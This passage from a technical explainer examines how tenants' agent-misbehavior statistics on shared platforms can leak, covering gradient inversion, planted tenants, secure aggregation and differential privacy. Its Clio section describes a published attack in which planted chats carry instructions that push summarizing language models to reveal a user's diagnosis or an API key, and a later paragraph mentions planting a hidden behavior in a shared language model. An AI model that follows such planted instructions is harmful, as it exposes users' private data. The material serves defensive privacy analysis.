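In some cases, an attacker can recover exact records. *No More Guessing* (2026) reports an attack that perfectly reconstructed at least 25% of a client's 1,024 records, and more than half in most of the settings tested. The attack took 30 rounds and used specially chosen values in one layer of the model, so it represents a server that manipulates training rather than one that only reads the updates it receives. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) cautions that the risk in realistic deployments can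 differ from what controlled demonstrations show. It also cites a Swedish regulator's view that such attacks are difficult but could expose another participant's private information.

### Sharing answers instead of parameters

Some platforms might ask tenants to share only their models' answers to a common set of test cases. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) shows that these answers can also reveal what a tenant's data look like. In federated distillation, each client trains its own model, runs public examples through it and sends the results to a server. The server averages the results and returns them to the clients for further training.

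The attack relies on a model's tendency to favor categories that were common in its training data. In one test, Shi and colleagues trained an image classifier on data with many cats and trucks. For pictures of horses, it assigned an average probability of 57% to horses, 22% to cats and 7% to trucks, even though the pictures contained no cats or trucks.

A server can exploit this by choosing the same number of public examples from each category and averaging the probabilities that one client's model gives:

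estimated share of category m = average probability of category m over all the examples

On an agent platform, the public examples might be 500 recorded sessions with equal numbers of each type of misbehavior. If B's detector often flags hidden instructions in sessions that contain none, B has probably seen many such attacks. The estimate is rough because the model's answers also depend on what each session actually contains, as with the horses. Shi and colleagues average the estimates over many rounds to reduce fluctuations, and report that their attacks generally work better when clients' data are more evenly spread across categories. The attack also requires the server to see each client's answers before averaging them.

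### Inferring an incident from a recommendation

KYA doesn't train a shared model, but the recommendations it sends back may still help identify a tenant. After the sanctions-evasion incident in Quadri's example, the vendor recommends that peer banks raise the risk-score multiplier for their sanctions-lookup tool from 1.20 to 1.30. Only banks that have opted in receive recommendations. Each bank's system checks the recommendation's signature and expiration date, confirms that the change makes the rules stricter, and by default waits for a risk officer to approve it.

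This example is reasoned from the design and is not a measured attack. Suppose B had the sanctions incident and A receives the recommendation that week. A can see which tool the recommendation concerns and, because recommendations can only tighten a tenant's settings, can guess that something went wrong. If the vendor chooses larger increases for more serious incidents, the increase from 1.20 to 1.30 also gives A some idea of how serious this one was.

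The recommendation doesn't identify the bank, so A needs other clues. Without any, and assuming that exactly one of the other four banks had an incident, the chance that it was B is 25%. If A knows that only B and D run sanctions-screening agents, the chance rises to 50%. Suppose A also hears that B had an outage that week. If banks have outages in 50% of incident weeks but only 5% of normal weeks, the chance for B, with all four banks as candidates, is

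0.50 / (0.50 + 3 × 0.05) = 77%

The vendor could reduce this by sending recommendations together once a month. B's outage would then be weaker evidence, because even a bank without an incident has a 19% chance of an outage over four weeks. The vendor could also issue some recommendations in response to public research or new regulations, so a recommendation wouldn't always mean a tenant had an incident.

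| What A knows, and how the vendor sends recommendations | Chance that B had the incident |
|---|---|
| Only the recommendation, sent the same week | 25% |
| Only B and D screen for sanctions | 50% |
| B had an outage that week | 77% |
| Both of these facts | 91% |
| B had an outage that month, monthly batch | 51% |
| The same, and half of all recommendations have public causes | 31% |

The exact percentages depend on the assumed outage rates, but the comparison shows why timing matters. A fixed delay would help much less than a batch, because if A learned that the vendor always waits two weeks, it would look for outages two weeks earlier. A random delay of up to a month would make the date harder to work out, though both methods would leave other banks exposed to the same problem for longer.

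The vendor could also make the subject less specific, for example by tightening all customer-screening tools at once. This would add candidate banks but cause unnecessary reviews at every tenant that accepted the change. A prompt, specific warning is probably worth the risk to B if an attack is still spreading. The vendor can wait for the monthly batch if the problem is a configuration error that outsiders can't exploit.

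### Millions of parameters or a handful of rates

Kale argues that a trained model is riskier than a simple statistic because an update can contain millions of values, the same tenants contribute in many rounds, and anyone with access to the finished model can keep querying it. The dashboard in the earlier example publishes 1,040 values a year. If only one in every 1,000 parameters of a million-parameter model carried separate information, a single round would release 1,000 useful values, about as many as the dashboard publishes in a year.

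Results about models therefore don't automatically apply to anomaly rates and tempo:

| Finding | What the attack relied on | Would it work on a few weekly rates? |
|---|---|---|
| No More Guessing recovered exact records | A large update and a manipulated model | No, because a rate has too few values to contain the records |
| Zhang and colleagues inferred a party's mix of data | Many queries to a shared model | Not in this form, because a published rate doesn't answer queries |
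| Shi and colleagues inferred a client's mix of categories | One client's answers to many test cases | Not needed if the client already reports counts by category |
| Röder and colleagues grouped organizations by attack | A separate update from each one | Perhaps, if each tenant reports detailed counts by type and hour |

Simple rates can still reveal an unreported property if the two are closely related. Suppose sanctions lookups make up 6% of a bank's actions, and similar banks need one lookup for each domestic customer but three for each international one. Someone who knows how many customers the bank has and how many actions its agents take can estimate how many of those customers are international. This method needs a stable relationship between the rate and the unreported property, but it doesn't need shadow models. The attacker still has to separate that bank's rate from the pooled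 one.

An operator can often warn tenants without sending them a trained model. After the attack on B, the other banks might need only a rule that blocks unapproved tool calls while an agent processes an uploaded document. That rule would still suggest what kind of attack had occurred, but it wouldn't give other tenants a detector they could query for months to learn about B's customers.

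## Planted tenants and accounts

A minimum number of contributors protects a tenant only if the other contributors are real companies that keep their figures private. An attacker can get around the minimum with planted tenants, which are accounts the attacker controls and adds to a cohort to isolate or influence others. Security researchers often call this a Sybil attack. If the minimum is k, the attacker supplies k − 1 members and subtracts their figures from the published result, which leaves the target's figures.

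### Isolating bank B with four fake lenders

Suppose the operator requires five contributors and publishes figures for each combination of region and type of lending. B is the only eastern bank that lends to consumers, so its group has one member and the operator withholds the figures. An attacker then opens four accounts, describes each as an eastern consumer lender, and runs a small agent on each that takes 1,000 actions a week and sets off 4 flags. The group now has five members, and the operator publishes its total:

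| | Actions | Flags | Anomaly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published total | 304,000 | 6,016 | 1.979% |
| Four planted tenants | 4,000 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Difference (bank B) | 300,000 | 6,000 | 2.0% |

Publishing only the pooled rate wouldn't help, because the planted tenants are so small that 1.979% is almost exactly B's own rate. If the operator published a simple average of the five rates, 0.72%, the attacker would calculate

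5 × 0.72% − 4 × 0.4% = 2.0%

Rounding that average to 0.7% would still put B between 1.65% and 2.15%, far above its normal rate.

The attacker can also open the accounts before B joins the platform. The group then has four members, so the operator publishes nothing. When the operator does publish a figure, the attacker learns that a fifth lender has joined and what its rate is.

The p% rule would catch these fakes because B supplies 99.7% of the group's flags. To pass at p = 15, each planted tenant would need about 300 flags and 15,000 actions a week. In Quadri's design, the customer's own systems count flags and actions, so a planted tenant could probably make up its counts. If the operator counts them instead, the attacker has to pay for 60,000 real actions a week in total.

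Planted tenants are much less useful in a cohort that already contains all five banks, because subtracting the planted tenants' flags leaves the same 8,200 flags that the operator would have published anyway.

### How Clio summarizes conversations

The most detailed test of this kind of attack involves chat accounts. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. It has four main stages:

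1. A language model summarizes one aspect of each conversation, such as the task, and leaves out private information.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters. It discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. Another model writes a title and short description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
4. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

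Tamkin and colleagues count anything that identifies a person or a small business as private. In their own test on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. They say a formal guarantee is difficult to give for free text, so they rely on several imperfect layers so that one can remove what another misses.

### Extracting a diagnosis from Clio

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested those layers on a local copy of Clio. The attacker wants to learn which disease a particular user mentioned to a chatbot. They know the user's age, gender and one symptom, and have a list of 47 possible diseases. They also know which models Clio uses and its minimum cluster size. They can open accounts, submit chats and read the published descriptions, but can't see anyone else's conversations.

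In the experiments, Clio described only clusters of at least 50 chats, so the attacker submitted 49 that resembled the target's. If Clio grouped the target's chat with them, the cluster reached 50 and Clio described it. Otherwise, Clio discarded the cluster. The planted chats also contained instructions meant to make Clio's models include the target's medical details in the description.

For ethical reasons, Annamalai and colleagues used 100 synthetic medical chats as targets. They mixed these with 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. In one version of the attack, the attacker named a disease only when a description matched the target and mentioned one:

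| Models running Clio | Targets for whom the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 65%" therefore comes from Qwen, although Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. Even with Claude, the attack revealed much more than could be guessed from the known facts. For the same 17% of targets, guesses based only on age, gender and symptom were right less than a quarter of the time.

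The attack became much less effective as the dataset grew, because the planted chats were less likely to end up in the target's cluster. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack named a disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure is two people out of 100, so the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%. Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a few people with certainty is a serious breach. That standard is fair for a system that promises privacy to everyone, but it doesn't mean a typical user is at much risk.

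An attacker who doesn't know the minimum can submit more chats, but this makes the target's chat less likely to be read by the model that writes the cluster's description, because that model reads only 50 chats from the cluster. With 1,000 planted chats among 100,000 others, Clio running on Claude grouped them with 9% of targets. The 50 chats would include the target's about 5% of the time, so the attacker's overall chance is about 1 in 220.

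The auditing model in Clio's last stage flagged none of the 163 clusters from which the attacker had extracted a disease. Annamalai and colleagues also tried the attack on an API key, a code that gives software access to a service, which is closer to a business secret. With Claude models, they recovered the key from 56 of 100 chats. The user in each chat asked for the key to appear unchanged in the finished app, which probably made it more likely to survive the first stage.

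### Anthropic's response and the outside audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the overall risk. The company said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content in the summaries and descriptions, and restrictions on access to Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced the results of a pilot that gave outsiders a new way to use the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups received cluster descriptions and counts but no conversations, and Anthropic published the same outputs.

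Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an outside audit of those outputs. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users. They couldn't identify any, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which would make such links harder.

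The appendix discusses planted conversations, so Annamalai and colleagues are only partly right when they reply that neither the audit nor Anthropic's report considered a researcher, or someone a researcher knows, who plants conversations to expose a user. Anthropic argues that the attacker wouldn't know the study's question or dates, and that the conversations would have to get through random sampling, form a tight cluster and pass automated and human review. It considers such an attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

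However, Anthropic treats the malicious researcher as a separate case and doesn't discuss a researcher who tells an accomplice the study's questions in advance. The auditors also received finished clusters, so they couldn't have tested an attack that must begin before Anthropic draws the sample. Their result is good evidence that the published clusters don't identify people, but it provides little evidence about planted conversations.

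Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best argument. If a study randomly sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. The target's conversation would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included, and the attacker can't improve those odds.

Annamalai and colleagues respond that malicious actors reportedly submit this many conversations routinely. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) confirms that networks of fraudulent accounts exist and that other developers use them to copy Claude's abilities. It estimates that new defenses have cut the data these developers collect by 90% to 99%. This estimate doesn't show how many planted chats would get through, since an attacker on Clio only needs to submit text and has no use for Claude's answers.

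### From chat accounts to business tenants

An anomaly rate is a number, so an attacker can't plant instructions that make it reveal a diagnosis or an API key. But the attacker can subtract the planted tenants' contributions exactly, and two of the obstacles that protect Clio's users are missing. A weekly total normally includes every tenant, including the target. And if cohorts are based on the region and industry that tenants declare, the attacker can place planted tenants in the target's cohort instead of relying on software to group them together.

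Annamalai and colleagues suggest a similar attack on an OpenAI system that sorts chats into fixed categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. An attacker could fill most of that minimum with planted users, though the researchers haven't tested this. Clio also publishes some counts. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 have low frustration and 29% have medium, so readers can work out that the last one was high. Most readers wouldn't know whose conversation it was, but an attacker who had planted the other 99 might.

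A business tenant should cost more to fake than a chat account, because a platform can require a registered company, a signed contract and a minimum payment. The attacker needs only four tenants when k = 5, however, and a rival bank may already own four registered subsidiaries. The reward may also be greater. A competitor or an investor could profit from learning that B had an incident, so Anthropic's argument about effort and reward is weaker here. (Its pilot excluded data from Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the audit didn't cover business accounts.)

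### Planted values in medians and shared models

An attacker who plants tenants can subtract their figures from a total to get the total for the real tenants, but planted tenants can make other statistics reveal more. An alert threshold of three times the median rate hides B's bad week only if every tenant is real. If an attacker adds four tenants with rates of 10% to the five banks, the median becomes the fifth-lowest of the nine rates, which is B's 2.0%. The threshold rises from 1.5% to 6%, and the attacker divides it by three to get the highest rate at any real bank.

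The change would also prevent an alarm at a bank with an incident as bad as B's. KYA's ban on looser settings would stop banks from adopting the 6% threshold, but it wouldn't keep B's rate private, because the attacker's own tenants would still receive the recommendation.

The attack on a total also works on federated learning. Suppose B trains a shared detector with the four small planted tenants, which send updates that change nothing. B supplies 98.7% of the actions, so when its training raises a parameter by 0.80, the shared parameter rises by 0.79. The same holds for every parameter, so the attacker gets B's whole update almost unchanged, even with secure aggregation.

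Planted text can increase leakage from systems that use language models. Annamalai and colleagues cite earlier attacks on assistants that look up documents before answering. In those attacks, planted material helped attackers test whether a document was present or reconstruct its contents. An operator that used a language model to summarize tenants' incident notes would face the same risk as Clio, even if its dashboard showed only numbers.

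### Deciding who may join a cohort

No minimum group size can rule out planted members. In *STAR*, Davidson, Sahib and colleagues (2022) propose a protocol that lets a server read a value only after enough clients have reported the same one. They concede that a dishonest server could add fake clients, and call such attacks "an unavoidable consequence of building any threshold aggregation system". They suggest certifying identities and keeping the collection period short. On an agent platform the attacker is a tenant rather than the server, but identity checks would help there too.

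Counting tenants with the same owner as one contributor, as SDCTools recommends, would stop a bank from using its own subsidiaries, but not from using a front company or a cooperative partner. The operator can allow for fake contributors it fails to detect by raising the minimum number of contributors. If it wants at least five real contributors and thinks an attacker could add four fake ones, it needs a minimum of nine.

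A waiting period also makes the attack more expensive. If new tenants don't count toward the minimum for their first three months, an attacker has to maintain four convincing businesses for that long. An attacker who hears that B had an outage can't open new accounts in time to isolate that week's figures. The drawback is that a new cohort of real companies would have to wait three months for its first figures.

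Assigning tenants to cohorts at random works much better, at least against an attacker with few planted tenants. On a platform with 100 real tenants and four planted ones, the chance that all four land in B's group of five is about 1 in 4.4 million. With 50 planted tenants, the chance that B's group contains no other real tenant rises to 1.2%. If the operator drew new groups every week, the chance of this happening at least once in a year would be about 46%, so the operator should keep the groups fixed. But a bank learns less from being compared with a random group than with other banks, which limits where an operator can use random assignment.

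Contribution caps are less useful against isolation. If no tenant could add more than 1,500 flags to a total, the attacker with four planted tenants would still learn that B had at least 1,500, above its usual 1,320. The cap would hide how bad the week was from the attacker, but also from the other banks, since the five-bank total would be 3,700, only 5% above a quiet week's 3,520. Caps are more useful against planted tenants that try to inflate a total, since each could add at most 1,500 flags.

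An operator might also look for tenants whose agents behave suspiciously alike, but it has to see their individual figures to do so. Anthropic faces the same conflict with Clio. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a separate safety version whose results a small number of authorized staff can trace to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that this version drops the minimum cluster size and helped them find networks of automated accounts. An operator that doesn't want to see individual figures can still check contracts, payments and ownership records before admitting a tenant to a cohort.

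## Hiding individual reports from the platform operator

Cryptography and special hardware can both let an operator add up individual figures without seeing them. They keep bank B's 6,000 flags from a curious employee, an intruder or a court, because the operator never holds B's row of the table. The published total stays the same, so readers can still work out as much from it as before.

### Masks that cancel in the sum

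Suppose banks A, B and C want the operator to learn only their total number of flags, 7,400. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 99,999, called a mask. One bank in the pair adds the mask to its flag count and the other subtracts it from its own. The arithmetic wraps around at 100,000, so −25,609 becomes 74,391.

| Bank | Flags | Masks | Number sent to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
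| A | 1,000 | + 37,512 + 81,240 | 19,752 |
| B | 6,000 | − 37,512 + 5,903 | 74,391 |
| C | 400 | − 81,240 − 5,903 | 13,257 |
| Sum | 7,400 | 0 | 7,400 |

The three numbers add up to 107,400, which wraps around to 7,400. The operator can't work out B's flag count from 74,391 alone, because the right masks could have turned any count into that number.

If C goes offline before sending its number, the other two numbers add up to 94,143, which still includes the masks that A and B share with C, a total of 87,143. Each bank has therefore split the secret behind its masks into pieces beforehand and given one to every other bank. When C disappears, A and B hand over their pieces of C's secret so the operator can subtract 87,143 and get 7,000. *Scale-MIA* (2023) credits this protocol to Bonawitz and colleagues and lists tolerance of dropouts as one of its strengths.

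The recovery step creates a new risk. If C was only slow and its 13,257 arrives later, the operator now knows C's masks and can work out that C had 400 flags. Each bank therefore adds a private mask and splits that into pieces too. If a bank drops out, the others release their pieces of its shared masks, and if its number arrives, they release their pieces of its private mask. They never release both for the same bank.

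Dropouts also shrink the group. The 7,000 total covers only A and B, so A can subtract its own 1,000 and get B's exact figure. A minimum cohort size therefore has to apply to the number of reports that arrive, and Kale would bar the coordinator from completing a round with too few reports.

The number of pieces needed to rebuild a secret determines how much collusion the protocol can withstand. If the five banks set it at three, a round can survive two dropouts. But if A, C and D gave their pieces to the operator, it could unmask B and E separately. Without the operator, those three banks could only work out that B and E had 6,300 flags together. Requiring four pieces is safer, but the round then fails if two banks drop out. The banks also have to verify one another's identities, because an operator that relays their messages could otherwise pose as all of B's partners.

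### Splitting each report between two servers

The banks can avoid this coordination by using two servers. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, set out a common way for such servers to work together. Each bank splits its count into two random-looking shares that add up to the real number, again wrapping around at 100,000, and sends one to each server:

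| Bank | Flags | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 90,455 | 10,545 |
| B | 6,000 | 48,213 | 57,787 |
| C | 400 | 12,006 | 88,394 |
| D | 500 | 71,330 | 29,170 |
| E | 300 | 3,918 | 96,382 |
| Sum | 8,200 | 25,922 | 82,278 |

Each server adds up its own column. Together, the two sums come to 108,200, which wraps around to 8,200. If a bank goes offline before sending its shares, the servers leave it out, and no other bank has to help.

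The method fails if the two servers combine their shares. The platform operator can run one server, but a company with no reason to help spy on tenants, such as an audit firm, has to run the other. If the same cloud account hosts both, anyone who breaks into that account could read every report.

The protocol is close to becoming an internet standard. The working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has reached consensus on the draft (version 20, October 20, 2026), but the IETF has not yet published the final version. Kale considers the protocol insufficient for federated learning, which involves large updates and repeated rounds. A weekly report with a few counts is much closer to what the protocol was designed for, although the protocol doesn't track privacy loss from one week to the next.

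### Checking a number that nobody can read

Hiding individual reports makes it easier for a tenant to lie. A planted tenant could send shares of a false count of 90,000 flags, and neither server could detect that this one report had distorted the total. To prevent this, each tenant can attach a proof that its number is within an agreed range.

Suppose the limit is 8,191, the largest number that fits in 13 binary digits. B writes its 6,000 as 1011101110000 and splits each digit into two shares. A digit b is valid if

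b × (b − 1) = 0

which is true only when b is 0 or 1. B also sends the servers shares of a short proof. By exchanging a few numbers, they can confirm that all 13 digits pass without learning any of them. (Real systems wrap around at a large prime number instead of 100,000, because some other values would pass the test at 100,000.)

The proof limits how much an organization can lie about its flags, but it doesn't show whether the organization lied. B could report no flags in the week of its incident and still pass. The limit also has to be high enough to allow the largest honest report, so E, with 300 real flags, could claim 27 times as many.

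Kale describes the range proof as a compromise between hiding reports and inspecting them for sabotage, and asks for feedback on whether it would work for model updates. An operator could instead let a trusted party inspect each report, or check only the final result for signs of tampering. For simple counts, the range proof seems the best choice because it takes little computation and no one has to see the reports.

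### What the sum still reveals

When all five banks take part, the operator sees only the total of 8,200 flags. Bank A can still subtract its own 1,000 flags from that total to get an estimate only 20% above B's actual count. Readers can also still compare the totals from before and after B leaves.

Secure aggregation can remove the protection of the p% rule, because the operator must know the two largest contributions to apply it. An operator that sees only the sum can't tell that B supplied 73% of the flags, so it would publish totals that a statistical office would withhold.

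Hiding the reports doesn't help either when a total covers a tool that only B uses. In *Secure Gradient Aggregation with Sparsification for Resource-Limited Federated Learning*, Sami and Güler (2024) found that conventional secure aggregation can similarly reveal sensitive data when participants share only a small part of each model update.

Without added noise, only the other participants' data hides a tenant's contribution, as *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) explains. In the incident week, the other four banks together supply just 2,200 flags to hide B's 6,000.

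### Reconstructing data from a combined update

A model update contains far more information than a count, so an attacker may be able to separate the contributions without knowing the other participants' figures. Kale warns that this has already happened in small cohorts with a curious participant, even when participants rounded their updates to fewer possible values, and cites *Client-Side Gradient Inversion Attack in Federated Learning Using Secure Aggregation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

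*Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data* (Wilson, Yue and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated a similar attack by a participant that follows the rules. The participant saves the shared model from two consecutive rounds and subtracts one from the other, which gives the average update from all participants. It then creates random images, calculates the update they would have produced, and adjusts the images until that update matches the real average.

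The attack produced recognizable images in tests with two, four and eight participants, each training on 16 images, but the results became noisier as the number of participants grew. The raw results were 32 pixels wide, compared with 128 for the originals. An image-generating model sharpened them and improved a standard measure of visual similarity by 20% to 30%. Another version produced photorealistic images, which are weaker evidence of a leak because the generator can invent details.

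Wilson and colleagues didn't run a secure aggregation protocol, but their attacker used only the averaged result, which such a protocol would still reveal. The test conditions favored the attacker. The model was untrained, each participant used the same 16 images for all three training steps, and the attacker already knew the image labels and the total number of images. Larger batches made the reconstructions worse, and so did more training steps when there were many participants. A bank that trains on hundreds of thousands of agent actions would be a much harder target.

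The attack also doesn't show which participant supplied each image. *SRATTA* (2023) partly overcomes this limitation by recovering samples from securely aggregated models and grouping those from the same participant. If one sample in a group identified bank B, the attacker could attribute the rest to B.

A dishonest operator can do more than a curious tenant because it controls the model that tenants train. *LOKI* (2023) describes a server that alters the model to make each participant's data easier to separate, and recovers 76% to 86% of the samples from the combined update of 100 participants. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a server with access only to combined updates extracts enough information about the training data to plant a hidden behavior in a shared language model. Stronger protocols let participants verify the aggregation, but they still require a lot of computing resources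 for models with billions of parameters.

Like the earlier attacks on model updates, these matter for platforms that train a shared detector, not for weekly flag counts.

### Google's analysis inside trusted hardware

Secure aggregation works well for sums but is hard to use for anything else, such as a median or a text summary. Trusted hardware can run almost any calculation. It is a protected part of a server, with memory that the server's owner can't read, and it can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

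Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a system that Google built this way to study how people use its AI tools:

1. A user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it.
2. A key service, itself inside trusted hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs.
3. A small language model reads each upload separately and assigns it to a category, such as the topic of a transcript.
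4. Another program limits how much any upload can affect the result, adds up the categories and adds random noise.
5. Google's analysts receive only the noisy totals.

The programs are open source, and devices upload data only if a public log lists the key service's software and the rules for processing the data. Outsiders therefore don't need Google's help to check what its servers are allowed to do. The key service stops analysts from using an upload more times than the rules allow. Google has used the system to find out what people record with its Recorder app.

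This design should resist the attack on Clio better than Clio does. The language model starts afresh for each upload, so instructions in planted chats can't change how it processes the target's chats. The noise also limits what an attacker can learn about any one upload from the final totals, even if the attacker supplied all the others.

Planted data can still cause problems in places designers might overlook. Google's system uses the 83rd percentile of the data to automatically set how many categories one upload may count toward. Suppose an attacker combines Alice's upload with 82 that have one category and 17 that have two. The 83rd value is then always Alice's own, just as four planted tenants could turn a median into B's rate. Google therefore adds noise to this setting.

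An agent platform could also run the p% rule inside such hardware, where the program could see each bank's contribution but the operator couldn't. The design assumes that the hardware's manufacturer doesn't cooperate with the operator. It also currently protects each upload separately, so a bank that reports every day would get weaker protection than if the whole bank were the privacy unit. Google plans to support privacy units that cover longer periods, such as one user's data for a week.

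### Side channels in trusted hardware

Even if nobody can read a program's memory, its behavior may reveal something about the data through what are called side channels. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes two that an insider could use to get around the noise in Google's system.

The system uses several machines, each of which adds up part of the data and sends an encrypted subtotal to a final machine, which adds the noise. An insider who watches the network can't read the subtotals but can see their lengths, which can reveal information about a person. The researchers filled one machine with planted data about people using five apps on Android. If the person they were targeting also used Reddit on Android, the encrypted subtotal was 190 bytes long. If that person used Reddit on an iPhone, the machine needed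 a new category, and the length grew to 217 bytes.

In the other attack, the attacker monitors how much memory a machine uses. Programs often store categories in a table that expands when it fills up. In one test, the researchers filled a table with values up to 712,696, just below the point where it expands. Adding one more new value caused a visible spike in memory activity, while adding a repeated value didn't. The attacker needs access to the computer that hosts the protected program to see the spike, which makes this attack harder than watching the network.

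Google now adds a random amount of padding to messages so that their length no longer shows which category the target belongs to. If one upload could change the length by at most 27 bytes, the researchers' formula would add about 257 bytes on average under the middle of the three privacy settings they tested. The relative overhead halves each time the number of categories doubles. For memory, Bell-Clark and colleagues propose expanding the table at a slightly random point before it is full.

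Like noise added to a published total, both defenses limit what an observer can learn about one contributor but don't eliminate it. They leave four side channels open: the timing of messages, where a program reads or writes data, the order in which it runs its instructions, and changes in its encrypted memory. Message timing is visible on the network, but observing the other three currently requires full control of the host computer. An operator has that control over its own servers, so the hardware protects tenants better against a curious analyst than against a determined operator.

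An agent platform can avoid the message-length problem more simply when reports are short. If B's report lists only the types of misbehavior that occurred, it will be longer in the week of the incident. All the reports will be the same length if every bank reports a count for every type each week, including zeros, and each count takes up the same space.

### Kale's draft for agent platforms

Kale's IETF draft combines several of these methods for companies that run agents on a shared platform. Kale posted the first version in January 2026. The current version, 02, is dated July 2, 2026, and expires in early January 2027. The draft is one person's work in progress and the IETF has not endorsed it, so words such as "must" express Kale's recommendations, which no platform has to follow.

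Kale divides the work among separate roles. Secure aggregation hides the contents of B's reports, but some of these roles could still learn other things about B:

| Role | Task | What it could still learn about B |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Selects the cohort and runs each round | When B takes part or drops out |
| Aggregation service | Combines the reports | Only the sum, if its assumptions hold |
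| Privacy accountant | Tracks total privacy loss | Cohort sizes and noise settings |
| Policy authority | Decides who may join and how they may use data | Whether B is eligible |
| Audit log | Records rounds and decisions | B's history of participation |
| Verifier (optional) | Checks for approved software | What B's software reports about itself |

A model registry also stores each version of the shared model. B's absence from a round could be a clue if B shut down its agents during an attack.

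Kale recommends, but doesn't require, secure aggregation for tenants from different organizations. It does require a minimum cohort size, which the operator sets, and advises against lowering it when too few tenants take part. The minimum should be higher for distinctive tenants, long training runs and large updates.

Operators must also state the privacy unit, and Kale considers a user or a whole tenant often more relevant than a single record.

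A coordinator could still fill B's cohort with colluding tenants. Kale suggests choosing cohorts using a random number that the coordinator commits to in advance, and letting tenants check who took part. Signed records of each round would also help tenants confirm that the operator included their reports and published the correct result.

A separate IETF draft, at an earlier stage, describes FAIP, a protocol for pooling signals about agents' behavior across operators. The protocol is meant to do this without exposing any operator's proprietary data, but the draft leaves the methods for combining the data to later documents.

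Kale also considers a tenant that leaves and wants its influence removed from a shared model. Removing it completely requires retraining from a version that predates the tenant's first contribution, because deleting the tenant's stored updates doesn't undo what the model has already learned from them. But anyone who kept the old model could then compare it with the new one to learn about the tenant.

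## Differential privacy for a single release

Hiding bank B's report from the operator doesn't change the published total, so protecting B from readers means changing the total itself, usually by adding random noise. Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, defines how much noise is enough. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, describes it as a promise to contributors that the result will be about the same whether or not they contribute their data.

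### A limit on every membership test

Let M be the operator's method of turning tenants' data into a release, including any noise. Let D and D′ be two versions of the data that differ only in what one tenant reported. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible releases,

Pr[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in O] + δ

Suppose D contains B's incident and D′ contains an ordinary week at B. If ε and δ are both 0, every release is equally likely in both cases and reveals nothing about B. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no release is more than about 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other.

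The term δ allows for rare failures, which can expose all the data. A method that published every bank's figures once in a million weeks, and nothing in other weeks, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001. Operators therefore keep δ very small.

An attacker in the membership game is trying to tell two such versions apart. The definition limits every test the attacker could run:

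true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

*Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) cites Wasserman and Zhou (2010) for interpreting differential privacy as a limit on how well an attacker can test whether someone is in the data. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 2.7% of members, compared with 1% by random guessing. A second limit, with the roles of members and non-members swapped, also applies and matters more when ε is large. *Modulated learning for private and distributed regression with just a single sample* (2026) states that a method is differentially private if and only if every test obeys both limits.

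| ε | Most members caught at 1% false positives | Highest probability of membership, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

These limits are worst cases. Real attackers often do less well, and *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) points to a growing literature that compares the limits with the success of known attacks. But at ε = 5 or more, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, so any protection depends on what the attacker doesn't know.

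Strong privacy also limits how much an operator can publish. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) proves that if an operator publishes averages of enough metrics, all accurate to within a fixed error, the release can't satisfy differential privacy for any fixed ε and a small δ. The calculations below are for a single number.

### One action, one customer or one tenant

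The definition protects whatever may differ between D and D′, which is called the privacy unit. OpenDP's *The Local Model* uses taxi trips to show why the choice of unit matters. Protecting each trip hides whether a particular trip took place, but readers may still learn roughly how many trips a person took. Protecting the person hides whether they took any trips, but if nobody takes more than ten, it requires ten times as much noise as protecting each trip.

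The differences are much larger for the five banks' flag total. At ε = 1, the noise scale (defined below) equals the most that one unit can change the total, and the error is less than three times that scale 95% of the time. The table assumes that one loan applicant causes at most 30 flags and that the operator counts at most 10,000 flags per bank.

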